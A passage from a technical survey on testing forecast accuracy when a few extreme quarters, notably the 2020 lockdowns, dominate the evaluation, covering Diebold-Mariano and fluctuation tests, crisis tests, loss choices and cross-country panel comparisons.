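The corrections for short test periods do not help when a few quarters matter far more than all the others. The 2020 quarters dominated even twenty-year test periods. If a forecast beats its rival by a small margin in 80 quarters, adding three quarters in which it wins by an enormous margin raises its average lead but can turn its DM statistic from highly significant to insignificant.

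### Why an enormous win gives a statistic of 1

Suppose that one of the $P$ loss differentials equals $D$ and that the others are negligible beside it. With the plain sample variance, the DM statistic follows in three lines:

$$\bar d = \frac{D}{P},$$

$$\hat\gamma_0 = \frac{D^2}{P}-\frac{D^2}{P^2} = \frac{D^2}{P}\Big(1-\frac{1}{P}\Big),$$

$$|DM| = \frac{|\bar d|}{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_0/P}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/P}}.$$

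The size of the win, $D$, cancels out of the test statistic because it raises the average and the standard error in the same proportion. Over 83 quarters the statistic is 1.006 whether $D$ is a hundred or a million, so the test cannot reject the null hypothesis.

If $k$ quarters have the same huge differential, the same steps give

$$|DM| = \sqrt{\frac{k}{1-k/P}},$$

which is close to $\sqrt k$ in a long test period. Over 83 quarters it is 1.43 for two such quarters, 1.76 for three and 2.05 for four. Three crisis quarters cannot reach 1.96 on their own in any test period of 14 quarters or more. In the invented example with four euro area quarters, two differentials dominated and the formula gives 2.0. The original test's statistic of 2.18 therefore had little to do with how large the model's lead was.

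The statistic is highest when the shocks are equal. Allowing for correlation between quarters lowers it, because the crisis quarters are adjacent and their loss differentials look strongly correlated. Three equal shocks in a row give a statistic of about 1.1 over 83 quarters with a Bartlett bandwidth of 8.

Siliverstovs's euro area nowcasts are a real example. His figures for all 59 quarters imply a DM statistic, using the plain sample variance, of about 1.6 for the factor model against the historical mean and about 0.9 for the AR(2). A pooled test therefore could not confirm the factor model's success or the AR(2)'s failure.

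The same effect occurs in the paired t-test, where moving one observation further in the direction of the true difference can raise the p-value. Derrick, Broad and colleagues describe this as a paradox in *The impact of an extreme observation in a paired samples design*. Wisler (2026), in *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests*, derives bounds on how large an outlier can be and still increase the t-statistic. For the DM statistic with the plain variance, if the other differentials have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the statistic is highest when the remaining differential equals $m + v/m$. With a mean lead of 1.3 and a variance of 1.9, that is a lead of about 2.8, and any larger lead lowers the statistic.

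Iacone and colleagues prove a general version, using a Bartlett variance estimate whose bandwidth is small relative to $P$. What matters is the size of the shock relative to $\sqrt P$. If it grows more slowly than $\sqrt P$, the test works as usual. If it grows faster, $|DM|$ tends to 1, even when one forecast is truly better in every other quarter as well. On the borderline, one forecast leads by $\delta_1/\sqrt P$ in every quarter and by an extra $\delta_2\sqrt P$ in a single quarter, and the statistic tends to

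$$\frac{\sigma Z + \delta_1 + \delta_2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta_2^2}},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance without the shock. Take 80 quarters with a steady lead of 1.3 and $\sigma$ of 1.34. The statistic is then centred on 8.7 without a shock and on 2.9 with an extra lead of 52 in one quarter. In a long series of daily financial data, a shock would have to be far larger to do the same damage.

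### The US survey from 2000 to 2020

In *Comparing predictive ability in the presence of instability*, Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2026) use the US Survey of Professional Forecasters to demonstrate the problem. They compare the survey's median nowcast of nominal GDP (GDP before adjustment for prices) with a deliberately poor benchmark, a naive nowcast that repeats the previous quarter's level. Nominal GDP normally rises with both output and prices, so a forecast of zero growth is almost always too low, and a useful test should easily reject equal accuracy.

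| | 2000 Q1 to 2019 Q4 | 2000 Q1 to 2020 Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey RMSE | 0.608 | 0.769 |
| Naive RMSE | 1.289 | 1.941 |
| Relative RMSE | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Relative MSFE | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| DM statistic | −5.76 | −1.75 |
| 5% critical value | 2.26 | 2.25 |

The RMSEs imply that the survey's MSFE in the three quarters of 2020 was about 11% of the naive forecast's, half the ratio of the previous twenty years. Those quarters also account for about 61% of the survey's total lead in squared error. The test stopped rejecting its null hypothesis even though the survey's advantage over the naive forecast had grown.

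The 2024 version of the study used a narrower bandwidth, and its DM statistic shrank from −7.27 to −1.92, against a critical value of 2.03. Iacone and colleagues gave the ratios in that version as 0.22 and 0.16 and called them ratios of RMSEs, but the later figures show that they are ratios of mean squared errors.

### Testing one window at a time

One response is to compare forecasts over shorter stretches of the test period. Rossi (2021) argues in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that local measures of forecasting performance are more appropriate than averages, because economic predictors forecast well in some periods and not in others. She cites research on US stock returns in which most models that had done well, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later forecast worse than the historical mean.

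The fluctuation test, from Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, applies this idea to loss differentials. The researcher chooses a window of $L$ quarters, slides it through the test period and calculates at each position

$$F_s = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt L}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window } s} d_t,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance estimated from the whole test period. The largest absolute value of $F_s$ is the test statistic. Its 5% critical value is 3.39 if the window covers a tenth of the test period and 3.01 if it covers three tenths, both well above 1.96 because the researcher is searching over many windows.

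The hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate in every quarter. The theory assumes that the forecasters estimate their models on samples of limited length, and that the window is a fixed share of a long test period. The second assumption suits gradual changes in the economy better than a crisis that lasts three quarters.

Using a single estimate $\hat\sigma$ also leaves the test vulnerable to the problem it is meant to avoid. If one differential, $D$, is much larger than the rest, $\hat\sigma$ is about $|D|/\sqrt P$ and the largest $|F_s|$ is about $\sqrt{P/L}$. This gives 3.2 for the narrow window and 1.8 for the wide one, both below their critical values. With three equal shocks in a row and the bandwidth of 3 that Iacone and colleagues use, the values are about 3.8 and 2.2, so the test rejects only with the narrow window. The survey data show the same pattern. With 2020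 included, the most extreme value is −3.72 for the narrow window, which is significant, and −2.38 for the wide one, which is not.

A larger difference in accuracy can make the fluctuation test less likely to reject. Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, simulated a lasting change in relative accuracy two-thirds of the way through the test period. With a window covering three tenths of that period, the test's power rose to about 85% and then fell to about 70% as the change grew. The change inflates the variance estimate here too.

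They recommend tests that first fit one or more breaks in the average differential and then estimate the variance around the fitted averages, so the estimate excludes the shifts. But each segment the breaks create must cover at least 15% of the test period, or about 12 quarters out of 83, so these tests cannot isolate the spring and summer of 2020. The hypothesis being tested is that relative accuracy is constant, so a steady lead for one forecast does not count against it.

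### Testing whether the crisis was unusual

Iacone and colleagues propose two tests designed for very short disturbances. One is the end-of-sample test by Andrews, which they call the S test. For a crisis of $k$ quarters, its simplest form works as follows:

1. Fix the crisis quarters in advance.
2. Subtract the average of all $P$ differentials from each crisis differential, add up the results, square the sum and divide by $k$.
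3. Calculate the same quantity for runs of $k$ calm quarters, using an average from the calm period. (Andrews leaves the quarter being tested out of that average, which improves the test in small samples.)
4. Reject if the crisis value is higher than 95% of the calm values.

The test does not require the differentials to be normally distributed or the crisis to be long, because its critical value comes directly from the calm quarters. But it assumes that the differentials would have the same distribution in every quarter without a disturbance. The calm period must also be long enough to estimate the upper 5% of that distribution.

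In the survey data, the three differentials of 2020 add up to about −160, which is 151 below three times the overall average. The statistic is therefore $151^2/3$, or roughly 7,600, compared with a critical value of 10.9.

Andrews also suggested weighting the differentials to allow for correlation between quarters, with the correlation estimated from the whole sample. The statistic is then 0.21, below the critical value of 1.92, so the test does not reject. The shock inflates the estimated variances and covariances, much as it inflates the standard error of the DM test. When Iacone and colleagues estimated them from the calm quarters alone, the statistic was 3,060, against a critical value of 3.6.

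The other proposal, the MAX procedure, does not require the exact date of the disturbance. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and two colleagues published it in 2021 as a way to detect short periods in which US stock returns are predictable. The researcher finds the largest squared differential in a training period of $T^*$ quarters, then monitors new quarters up to quarter $E$. Any new squared differential above that maximum is a signal.

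If nothing has changed, the largest of the $E$ values is equally likely to fall in any quarter, so the chance of a false signal is $(E-T^*)/E$. With 80 training quarters and three monitored ones, that chance is 3/83, or 3.6%. This assumes that the training period is stable and that distant quarters have only limited dependence on each other. The survey's largest absolute differential was 6.0 before 2020 and 96.8 in 2020.

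The lengths of the training and monitoring periods determine the false signal rate. Monitoring the eight quarters of 2020 and 2021 after 80 training quarters would raise it to 9%, and the researcher could lower it only by finding more data from calm quarters.

### Simulated power

The 2024 version compares all four tests over 80 periods. Two forecasters each predict a series from a noisy reading of the same variable, and Iacone and colleagues multiply the variance of one forecaster's noise in some or all periods. The table gives the share of 10,000 simulations in which each test rejected its null hypothesis at the 5% level. The fluctuation test uses a window of three tenths of the periods.

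| Periods with extra noise | Noise variance multiplied by | DM | Fluctuation | S | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 4 | 100% | 99% | 5% | 6% |
| Last 20 | 4 | 55% | 88% | 15% | 15% |
| Last one only | 2 | 5% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Last one only | 4 | 5% | 3% | 43% | 34% |
| Last one only | 8 | 3% | 2% | 67% | 61% |

The S test detects the single noisy period slightly more often than the MAX procedure because it is given the date. Neither detects a lasting difference in accuracy, because then no single period stands out. The DM and fluctuation tests can detect a lasting difference, but they are weaker at detecting a single-period shock, and their power to detect it falls as the shock gets larger.

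In the published version, Iacone and colleagues chose the size of the lead and the shocks in their simulations to resemble the survey data. They gave one forecast a steady lead of 1.3 in most of the simulations, and added a much larger lead in the last one or three quarters.

| Steady lead | Extra lead in the crisis | Crisis quarters | DM | Fluctuation, narrow window | Fluctuation, wide window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
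| 1.3 | none | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 52 | 1 | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 52 | 1 | 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 1.3 | 13 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 1.3 | 26 | 3 | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 1.3 | 52 | 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The S and MAX tests rejected every time in all five rows with a shock. The DM test still detected the steady lead despite a shock in one quarter of 52, because the lead was large relative to the noise. Halving the steady lead to 0.65 reduced the DM test's power to 12% with the same one-quarter shock. Two good models differ much less than the survey and a forecast of zero growth, so a smaller shock would probably be enough to hide the difference between them.

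The narrow fluctuation window performs well here, but the researcher would have to know in advance that it suits the crisis. When the forecasts were equally accurate and neighbouring quarters had a correlation of 0.5, the test rejected equal accuracy 7% of the time with the narrow window and 15% with the wide one.

### Leaving the crisis out of the test

Iacone and colleagues conclude that forecasters should not pool the sample and should exclude short periods of extreme instability from the evaluation. This is good advice for testing accuracy in ordinary quarters. The survey was consistently more accurate than the naive forecast for twenty years, and an even larger advantage in three more quarters is no reason to doubt that. Excluding those three quarters restores the statistic to −5.76.

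However, excluding the dominant quarters changes the hypothesis. The test then covers only average accuracy in calm quarters and omits the errors that may harm users most. Without 2020, for example, the score of Siliverstovs's AR(2) does not reflect its explosive forecast for the third quarter of that year.

A test on calm quarters can also give strong but misleading evidence about average accuracy. Suppose a model's squared error is 1 lower than the benchmark's in normal quarters and 99 higher in a crisis, and each quarter has a 1% chance of being a crisis. The two forecasts are equally accurate on average. But there is a 45% chance that 80 quarters contain no crisis. If the model's lead in normal quarters is steady, a DM test on such a sample will almost certainly favour the model. A researcher who removes every crisis from the test period always creates such a sample.

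*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a related result for interval forecasts, which give a range for the outcome and miss when the outcome falls outside it. If there are no misses in the test period, the DM test compares only the widths of the intervals. When few misses are expected, every test with exact control of false rejections has almost no power, while the DM test rejects with probability close to one whether or not the null hypothesis is true.

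The S and MAX tests cannot show which model forecast the excluded quarters better. Both square the loss differentials, so a large loss raises the statistic as much as an equally large win. They can also reject when neither forecast has an advantage. Suppose that two equally accurate forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors that become ten times larger in a crisis quarter. The loss differential's standard deviation becomes a hundred times larger, and the S test for that quarter rejects more than 90% of the time. Even when a model's lead in 2020 was real, it came from one lockdown and its reopening, and a banking crisis might favour a different model.

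Harvey and his colleagues' version of the DM test uses a local average and keeps all the quarters, but it does not help much with a crisis this short. When three crisis quarters fall in the middle of an 83-quarter test period, the recommended smoothing rule gives them only about a third of the weight in the local average for those quarters, so most of the shock stays in the variance estimate. Harvey and his colleagues end their application to US output growth in 2019 because they considered growth forecasts unreliable during the pandemic. In a separate study, *Tests for equal forecast accuracy under heteroskedasticity*, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu propose tests that estimate how the variance of the differentials changes over time, but a three-quarter crisis also provides very few observations for that estimate.

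The advice works best when researchers exclude the crisis quarters from the test but still publish the results for them. They can take the crisis dates from an outside source, test the models on the calm quarters, and list each model's forecast and error for each crisis quarter. With three such quarters, the list is short and shows whether one model's lead came from the fall, the rebound or both.

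### Absolute and capped losses

Much of the difficulty comes from squaring the errors. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) describes the effect with the tail index $\kappa$. The probability of an error larger than $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\kappa}$, so extreme errors are more common when $\kappa$ is low, and the variance is infinite if $\kappa$ is below 2. Squaring an error halves its index. An error with an index of 3 has a finite variance, but its square has an index of 1.5 and an infinite variance, so the usual theory behind the DM test fails. The absolute error keeps the index of 3, so its variance is finite.

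When differentials have infinite variance, a DM test at the 5% level can reject a true null hypothesis as often as 70% of the time, and a longer test period does not help. Frederiksen and colleagues take critical values from subsampling, which recalculates the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data. They applied it to forecasts of extreme losses on emerging-market currencies. The standard test found one sophisticated model significantly better than all nine of its competitors, but with the new critical values the test did not find simple rolling-window forecasts significantly worse. The method suits long financial series better than samples of a few dozen quarters, which contain few separate stretches.

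Under absolute loss, the three quarters of 2020 would dominate the survey comparison much less. Under squared loss, the survey's average lead in those quarters was about 41 times its earlier lead. Under absolute loss, the ratio is only about 8 if we treat the RMSEs as typical errors. If the loss differentials in the calm quarters had a standard deviation of 0.7, similar to their average, the DM statistic for all 83 quarters would be around 5 in absolute value with a bandwidth of 8. The test could then include the crisis quarters without hiding the survey's lead.

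The choice of loss function also changes what the comparison measures. Squared loss favours forecasts of the mean outcome and absolute loss favours forecasts of the median, and the two can differ a good deal when a slump is possible but unlikely. Harvey and colleagues compared two models of UK house prices over 132 quarters from 1991 to 2023. One quarter ahead, an autoregression was significantly more accurate under absolute loss (p = 0.036) but not under squared loss (p = 0.44). Someone for whom one error of 12 points is as bad as 144 errors of 1 point should not switch to absolute loss just to obtain a significant result.

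A capped loss goes further, counting squared error only up to a limit $c^2$:

$$\ell(e) = \min(e^2, c^2).$$

No quarter can then add more than $c^2$ to the difference, so a single shock cannot dominate a long test period. In a short test period, the result can depend more on the cap than on which forecast is used. The table shows the ordinary t-test for the four euro area quarters, for which the 5% critical value is 3.18.

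| Loss | Average differential | t-statistic, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −69.9 | 1.89 |
| Absolute error | −4.7 | 2.06 |
| Squared error, capped at 5 points | −9.2 | 2.67 |
| Squared error, capped at 3 points | −1.2 | 0.94 |

A cap of 3 points hides the model's improvement in the two quarters when it reduced the error most. The model missed by 3 and 4 points and the benchmark by about 12 each time, but all four errors count as 3. A cap can also hide failures. With a cap of 5 points, the AR(2)'s miss of 30.5 points in the third quarter of 2020 counts the same as the historical mean's miss of about 12. To justify a cap, a user needs a reason why errors above it do no further harm, and few users of GDP forecasts could give one for 2020.

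## Adding observations from other countries, series and horizons

A lockdown lasting three quarters gives three forecast errors for one country, but 150 for fifty countries. Averaging over countries can therefore show fairly precisely which of two forecasters did better in the lockdowns of 2020. The average provides much less evidence about which would do better in another crisis, because all fifty countries went through the same crisis.

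### Comparing two forecasts at a single date

Suppose that two forecasters each predict growth in $n$ countries for the same quarter. The simplest test calculates the loss differential $d_i$ for each country and divides the average by a standard error based on the spread across countries:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

This is the ordinary t-test with countries in place of quarters. It requires the differentials to be independent across countries, which is doubtful in a lockdown because forecasters everywhere failed to predict the same pandemic.

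Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, describe a case in which the common shock does no harm. Forecaster $m$'s error in country $i$ is

$$e_{i,m} = \lambda_i f + u_{i,m},$$

where $f$ is the shock that hits all countries, $\lambda_i$ is country $i$'s sensitivity to it, and $u_{i,m}$ is specific to the country and the forecaster. If both forecasters missed the common shock by the same amount, the loss differential is

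$$d_i = e_{i,1}^2 - e_{i,2}^2 = u_{i,1}^2 - u_{i,2}^2 + 2\lambda_i f\,(u_{i,1}-u_{i,2}).$$

The largest term, $\lambda_i^2 f^2$, has cancelled. The last term averages to zero over many countries if the country-specific errors are independent of each other and of the sensitivities. The test is then valid conditional on the shock $f$. In simulations of this case with 50 or 100 countries, the test rejected a true hypothesis 4% to 5% of the time.

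However, forecasters often miss the common shock by different amounts. Suppose that growth in each of fifty countries equals its usual rate plus a common shock $f$ and an independent country-specific term $u_i$ with a standard deviation of 2 points. One forecaster always predicts the usual rate, and a pessimist always predicts 2 points less. The pessimist's squared error minus the other forecaster's is $4(f+u_i)+4$. In a lockdown with $f=-10$, this difference averages −36, with a t-statistic of about −32. In a boom with $f=10$, it averages +44, with a t-statistic of about 39.

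Both results are correct for this event. But if the common shocks average zero over time, the pessimist's squared error is 4 higher on average, and we couldn't learn that from the lockdown alone, however many countries we observed.

An analyst can also remove the common shock by subtracting each forecaster's average error across countries from their individual errors. In the example, the two forecasters' errors are then identical, because the pessimist had no idea which countries would suffer most. This comparison measures skill at predicting differences between countries, such as the much deeper slump in Spain than in Finland. It doesn't measure skill at predicting the size of the global slump, which many users care about more.

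### This lockdown and the next one

The loss differential in country $i$ during crisis $c$ can be written as

$$d_{c,i} = \delta + a_c + v_{c,i}.$$

Here $\delta$ is one forecaster's average advantage over all crises of this kind, $a_c$ is the extra advantage that this particular crisis happened to give, and $v_{c,i}$ varies independently across countries. With $C$ independent crises and $n$ countries, the average differential estimates $\delta$ with variance

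$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{Cn}.$$

To find out who did better in the lockdowns of 2020, an analyst must estimate $\delta + a_1$. The variance of that estimate is $\sigma_v^2/n$, which approaches zero as more countries are added. Predicting who will do better in another lockdown requires an estimate of $\delta$, and with data from only one crisis, its variance includes $\sigma_a^2$ however many countries there are. The prediction is also uncertain because the next crisis will have its own $a_c$.

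An analyst cannot estimate $\sigma_a^2$ from a single crisis, and so must assume a value for it to calculate a margin of error for the next crisis. Two crises would provide an estimate, but with one degree of freedom, for which the 5% critical value is 12.71.

### The effective number of countries

The same limit appears if every pair of countries' loss differentials has correlation $\rho$. By analogy with the effective sample size over time, $n$ countries are then worth

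$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

| Correlation between countries | 7 countries | 50 countries | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 50 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The 43 extra countries add almost nothing when the correlation between countries is 0.8. Over three independent quarters in one country, a model with an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations ranks first 64% of the time. Using fifty countries raises this to 65% at that correlation, and would raise it to 99% if the countries were independent.

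The correlation between countries cannot be estimated from a single date, because a common shock moves all the differentials together and leaves the spread between them unchanged. An analyst might still use the t-test across countries on one date to judge average accuracy over many such dates. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the differentials are normal, adding countries makes the test more likely to find a difference between equally accurate forecasts. It does so 67% of the time with seven countries and 89% of the time with fifty.

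The formula also applies to several series from one country, once the analyst puts their losses on a common scale, for example by dividing each by the benchmark's MSFE in calm years. US payrolls, industrial production and consumer spending all collapsed in April 2020, so for that month they probably provide little more information than a single series. Prices moved differently and might add more independent information, but skill in forecasting prices may have little to do with skill in forecasting output.

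### Tests for panels of countries and dates

Qu and colleagues also develop tests for panels, which contain several countries at several dates. Their panel DM test averages the loss differentials over countries at each date and then applies the usual DM test to the resulting series. The long-run variance of that series already includes the effect of any common shock, so the test requires no assumption about how countries are related. But it requires many dates, and a lockdown covers too few.

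Their time-block test applies Ibragimov and Müller's block test to averages over all countries, and it works with as few as two blocks of dates. The test requires the block averages to be roughly normal. Having many countries helps with this, but only if no single shock dominates them all. With one block each for before, during and after a crisis, a huge difference during the crisis pushes the t-statistic towards 1, as it does in the DM test.

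A country-group test averages over time within groups such as advanced economies or Latin America and treats the groups as independent observations. If a common shock makes the groups correlated, the analyst can estimate their covariances, using the dates as observations, and transform the averages to remove the correlation. With seven groups, this requires at least seven dates, and the simulations used 50 or more.

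The simulations show how badly a test can perform if it ignores the links between countries. The table below gives the rate of false rejections at the 5% level with 50 dates, when two common factors affect all the loss differentials.

| Test | 10 countries | 100 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Panel test treating countries as independent | 47% | 80% |
| Panel test allowing for correlation | 7% | 7% |
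| Five time blocks | 5% | 4% |
| Five country groups | 54% | 79% |
| Five country groups, correlation removed | 5% | 5% |

A longer sample does not help the test that treats countries as independent. With 1,000 dates it still rejected 46% and 81% of the time.

### IMF forecasts against private forecasters

Qu and colleagues applied their tests to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) growth and inflation forecasts for the years up to 2019. They compared these forecasts with Consensus Economics' survey of private forecasters, which covers 85 of the same countries for growth and 86 for inflation. They also compared the IMF's next-year forecasts with those from an AR(1). The table shows the panel DM statistics, with positive values favouring the IMF.

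| IMF forecast made in | Growth, against Consensus | Inflation, against Consensus | Growth, against AR(1) | Inflation, against AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the previous year | 0.98 | 2.08 | 1.45 | 6.56 |
| October of the previous year | 0.49 | 1.83 | 2.45 | 6.63 |
| April of the same year | 0.93 | 3.66 | – | – |
| October of the same year | 0.00 | 2.79 | – | – |

Even with 85 countries and up to 30 years of data, the test showed no significant difference between the two sets of growth forecasts. The IMF's same-year inflation forecasts were clearly better than the private ones overall, but for advanced economies alone the test statistics were only −0.10 in April and −1.13 in October. The advantage came from Latin America, former Soviet countries and other developing economies. Adding countries changes the average that the test measures, so a result that comes mainly from countries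 with more volatile prices is a poor guide to choosing an inflation forecast for Germany.

To allow for the financial crisis, Qu and colleagues also divided the data into 1995–2006, 2007–2009 and 2010–2019. They used a randomisation test, which reverses the signs of the block averages and counts how often the total exceeds the observed total in absolute value. In the comparison with the AR(1), the p-values for both growth forecasts were zero, which they describe as very strong evidence that the IMF was more accurate in at least one of the periods.

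The p-value of zero from three blocks overstates the result. With three blocks, the averages have only eight possible combinations of signs, and the p-value is zero whenever all three signs match. If each average is equally likely to be positive or negative, they all match a quarter of the time. The October forecasts have other support, including the panel statistic of 2.45. The April forecasts have much less, since the same randomisation test with single years as blocks gives a p-value of 0.20.

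Tests for single years come closest to the problem of judging forecasts in a lockdown. The IMF's growth forecasts and private ones were about equally accurate except in 2008, when the IMF's were better. Among the IMF's own inflation forecasts, those made in October of the previous year usually beat those made that April, as expected with six more months of information, and the difference was significant in six years. But for 2009 the October forecasts were significantly worse. Qu and colleagues explain that a sharp shock can reverse a trend that the later forecast had assumed would continue. An analyst with data only for 2009, even from many countries, could have concluded that older forecasts are better.

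Luck can produce a large difference in forecast accuracy in a few of 85 countries, just as it can put one of many equally good models first. In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (2020), Qu, Timmermann and Zhu developed tests that account for this when there are many forecasters, variables and dates. In one of these tests, the IMF's October forecasts of same-year growth were significantly better than private-sector forecasts in at least one country (p = 0.01), although the panel statistic was zero.

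### The G7 from 2020 to 2023

Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, pool seven countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They turn the IMF's forecasts into ranges based on the size of its errors over the previous 11 years. The 80% range extends above and below the forecast by the third-largest error, and the 50% range by the median error. An occasional extreme year therefore has little effect on the width of the ranges.

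They compare these ranges with ones from an AR(1) and a two-variable VAR, using the interval score. If a range with coverage $\tau$ runs from $l$ to $u$ and the outcome is $y$, the score is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{1-\tau}\,\big[\max(l-y,0)+\max(y-u,0)\big].$$

Each point by which the outcome falls outside a range adds 10 to the score for an 80% range and 4 to the score for a 50% range. Lower scores are better. The next table gives a weighted sum of the two scores for 2020–2023, averaged over countries and years.

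| Forecast made in | Growth: IMF | Growth: AR(1) | Growth: VAR | Inflation: IMF | Inflation: AR(1) | Inflation: VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October of the same year | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| April of the same year | 0.77 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| October of the previous year | 2.51 | 2.70 | 2.67 | 1.74 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| April of the previous year | 2.51 | 3.12 | 3.34 | 2.24 | 1.37 | 1.53 |

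The IMF ranges scored better for growth at three of the four horizons and worse for inflation at three. Becker and colleagues call these scores illustrative because selecting extreme years creates the forecaster's dilemma. They also acknowledge that pooling seven countries does not multiply the effective sample size by seven. Japan drops out after 2020 for lack of data, which leaves 25 country-years. With a correlation of 0.8 between countries and none between years, these are equivalent to about five independent observations.

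The 80% inflation ranges made in April of the previous year contained the outcome in only 6 of the 25 cases. If the cases were independent and the ranges correct, the chance of so few successes would be about three in a billion. If all the countries moved together, the result would be equivalent to roughly three misses in four years, with a probability of about 3%. The ranges were probably too narrow, but the evidence is far weaker than it would be from 25 independent cases.

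The slow response to extreme years helped for growth but hurt for inflation. After the huge growth errors of 2020, the IMF ranges stayed fairly narrow, and later errors were moderate. For inflation, the ranges were already narrow and widened too slowly as errors grew. Neither episode alone could establish whether a slow response is generally good.

For formal tests, Becker and colleagues used the whole period from 2013 to 2023 and averaged the scores over countries before applying the DM test. Four of the 24 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, all in favour of the IMF ranges for growth at long horizons. With 24 correctly sized tests, about one false rejection would be expected. They note that their tests have low power because the sample covers so few years.

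They also tried ten more countries, including China, India and Brazil, and the IMF ranges again beat two simpler benchmarks. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the G7, but the new data cover the same years and so the same global shocks. They plan to publish forecasts in real time and evaluate them in 2029, which will add new years.

Pooling countries also does not remove measurement errors that all of them share. At the shortest horizon, the IMF ranges generally beat the VAR for 2013–2023 when Becker and colleagues scored both against the IMF's own figures. The VAR typically did better when they used figures from the OECD, whose data they had used to estimate it.

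### Testing several horizons together

The G7 results also show how hard it is to rank forecasts that are more accurate at some horizons and less accurate at others. Testing four horizons separately raises the risk of at least one false positive from 5% to about 19% if the tests are independent. In 2021, Rogier Quaedvlieg published two tests that avoid this by assessing all horizons jointly. Let $d_{h,t}$ be the benchmark's loss minus the model's at horizon $h$, so positive values favour the model.

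The test of uniform superiority is for a model that is better at every horizon. It calculates a t-statistic at each horizon and keeps the smallest:

$$t_{\text{uniform}} = \min_h \frac{\sqrt P\,\bar d_h}{\hat\sigma_h}.$$

The test of average superiority lets gains at one horizon offset losses at another. The researcher chooses weights $w_h$, computes $\sum_h w_h d_{h,t}$ for each date and tests whether the average of this sum over time is positive. Both tests take their critical values from a block bootstrap that keeps all the horizons for a date together, which preserves the correlation between horizons.

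In the G7 growth scores for 2020–2023, the IMF ranges score worse than the VAR's at the shortest horizon, so they are not uniformly better. With equal weights they are better on average, at 1.57 against 1.90. For inflation they are worse on average, at 1.22 against 0.95. Equal weights favour the method that does better at long horizons, because all the scores are larger there. The two longest horizons account for 80% of the IMF's total for growth. A user who mostly needs same-year forecasts should choose other weights before seeing the scores.

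A joint test reduces the number of separate tests but does not add dates. Forecasts for 2020 made in April and October 2019 both missed the pandemic, so their losses are closely related. If the loss differentials at four horizons had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, they would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. With four annual dates, the bootstrap would also have very little data to resample.

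### Monthly and weekly data

With more frequent data, an analyst can see more precisely when a forecast failed. US consumer spending collapsed in April 2020 and began to recover in May, but a quarterly figure combines the two months. Monthly errors show whether a model missed only the fall or also the start of the recovery, and how quickly it adjusted to new data. Monthly data can also improve the forecasts, because the forecaster can use each release to correct the next one.

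Extra observations from the same crisis add much less evidence about other crises. Three quarters contain nine months or 39 weeks, but all of them belong to the same crisis and share the same $a_c$. If the loss differentials of any two periods within the crisis have a correlation of 0.5, nine months are equivalent to 1.8 independent observations and 39 weeks to 1.95. Even daily data could not be equivalent to more than 2.

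Only adding more crises reduces the term $\sigma_a^2/C$, so an analyst has to decide which events are similar enough to count. The restrictions of the following winter are one candidate, because governments tightened them at different times and by different amounts. But they involved the same virus, and businesses and households had already had months to adapt. The financial crisis of 2008–09 was more independent, but it had a different cause and a slower recovery.

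## Model rankings before, during and after the lockdowns

In calm years, a simple model that uses only a series' own past is often the most accurate, but models that use more data tend to overtake it after a large shock. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović found early signs of this in 2021. Machine-learning methods that can extrapolate became highly competitive on UK series during the pandemic, although the researchers could test forecasts for at most its first year. Newer studies cover several years after 2020 and include forecasting models that developers train in advance on huge collections of data, which may contain the months used for testing.

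Three recent studies score forecasts for the years before and after the start of 2020 separately. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts UK inflation. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests pretrained forecasters on New Zealand's GDP, and *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) tests them on 120 US series. A fourth study, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), scores language models only on figures that statistical agencies had not yet published.

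| Series and forecasts | Forecasts scored per sub-period | Before 2020 | From 2020 | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK inflation, macroeconomic data against a univariate model | 60 months (2015–2019), 59 (2020 to November 2024) | Univariate better at all 24 horizons | Macroeconomic data better at 19 of 24 | p = 0.037 and 0.024, on 2007–2024 |
| UK inflation, shop prices against a univariate model | The same | Univariate better at all 24 horizons | Shop prices better at 23 of 24 | p = 0.041 and 0.152, on 2007–2024 |
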